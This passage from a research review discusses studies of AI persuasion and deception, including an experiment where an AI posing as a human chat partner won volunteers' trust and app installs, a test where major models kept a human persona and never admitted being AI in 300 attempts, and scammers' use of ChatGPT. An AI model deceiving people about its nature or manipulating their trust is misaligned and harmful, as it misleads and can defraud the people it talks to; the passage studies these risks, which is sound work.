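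The 22 volunteers who finished trusted the AI partner more than the human one (p = 0.007). The difference was clearest for emotional trust, but the difference in how reliable the partners seemed could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The AI partner also got more people to install its app (46% compared with 18%).

These percentages correspond to about ten people who installed the AI's app and four who installed the human partner's. Chance would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time if all four also installed the AI's app, and about 18% of the time if nobody installed both. The human partner's app was a puzzle game and the AI's was a productivity tool, so some volunteers may also just have found one more appealing.

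The human partners were a fairly undemanding comparison because they were university staff who had six hours of training and chatted as part of their normal work. Real scammers have months of practice, and many work under threat of violence, so Gressel and colleagues caution that their results for the human partners probably understate what a real operation could do.

The AI's attentiveness seems to explain much of its success. The volunteers sent it 70% to 80% of all their messages, and one described it as "a very good listener". It could reply promptly, show interest and be kind without a subtle theory of what each person believed. Some volunteers briefly suspected that it was an AI, but nearly all of them accepted its excuses. Once the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified which one. They had evidently noticed some clues but had not acted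 on them when they had no particular reason to expect a machine.

Several of a game's rules did not apply in this study. The volunteers had their own goals, could say anything and had not agreed to play against a liar. But leaving was harder than in ordinary life, because the study required at least 15 minutes of chat with each partner every day. Even so, 10 of the 32 people who started the main study withdrew, and the results cover only those who stayed. The researchers attribute these withdrawals to lack of time or interest, which are also common reasons to stop answering a stranger. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether an AI could keep people talking in the first place.

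The models' training also did not stop them from deceiving people outside a game. In a separate test, Gressel and colleagues told models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to keep up a human persona, then asked them directly whether they were AI. None admitted it in 300 attempts.

Scammers already use language models on real victims. All 34 scam insiders interviewed from late 2024 onward reported using ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. None described a fully automated scam. Part of the reason was that trafficked workers' labor still cost less than the models.

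### What poor scores in games can rule out

CICERO persuaded people about half as often as other people did, and o3 almost never persuaded a rational target when it had to find out what the target wanted. This could be somewhat reassuring, because a model that struggles to get a Diplomacy player to change a single order seems unlikely to persuade a careful person to hand over their savings.

The argument is strongest for people who, like Diplomacy players, know that the other side has its own interests, have thought about what they want, and can check at least some of what they hear. A lawyer reading a rival company's offer is one example. Even in such cases, a low score is evidence only against the model tested, and both CICERO and o3 are much less capable than current models.

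The argument is much weaker for people who are off their guard, because an agent can influence them without the kind of mind modeling these games test. o3 often succeeded in influencing human targets while asking almost nothing about what they knew or wanted. Gressel and colleagues' agent gained trust largely by being attentive. An agent that is bad at finding werewolves could still influence a great many people this way, particularly if it can approach thousands of them and concentrate on those who respond.

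But in both of these studies, people had little to lose by giving way. The role-players who chose o3's proposal usually lost nothing by it, and the volunteers installed a harmless app. People have much better reasons to refuse when someone is persuading them to hand over their savings. The scammers whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed left that stage to their most skilled staff, because it requires improvising, reading emotions closely and responding quickly to resistance. These abilities are much closer to what Diplomacy and Werewolf require, so mind modeling may matter more when people have more to lose.

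Moore and colleagues (2026) propose a related test that varies how carefully targets think about what they hear. They expect human persuaders to do better than models like o3 when targets think carefully. Such an experiment could also vary how much targets stand to lose and let them leave at any time. Researchers would have to keep the stakes small, since they can't ethically let an AI deceive people out of large sums of money or keep up a false friendship for months.
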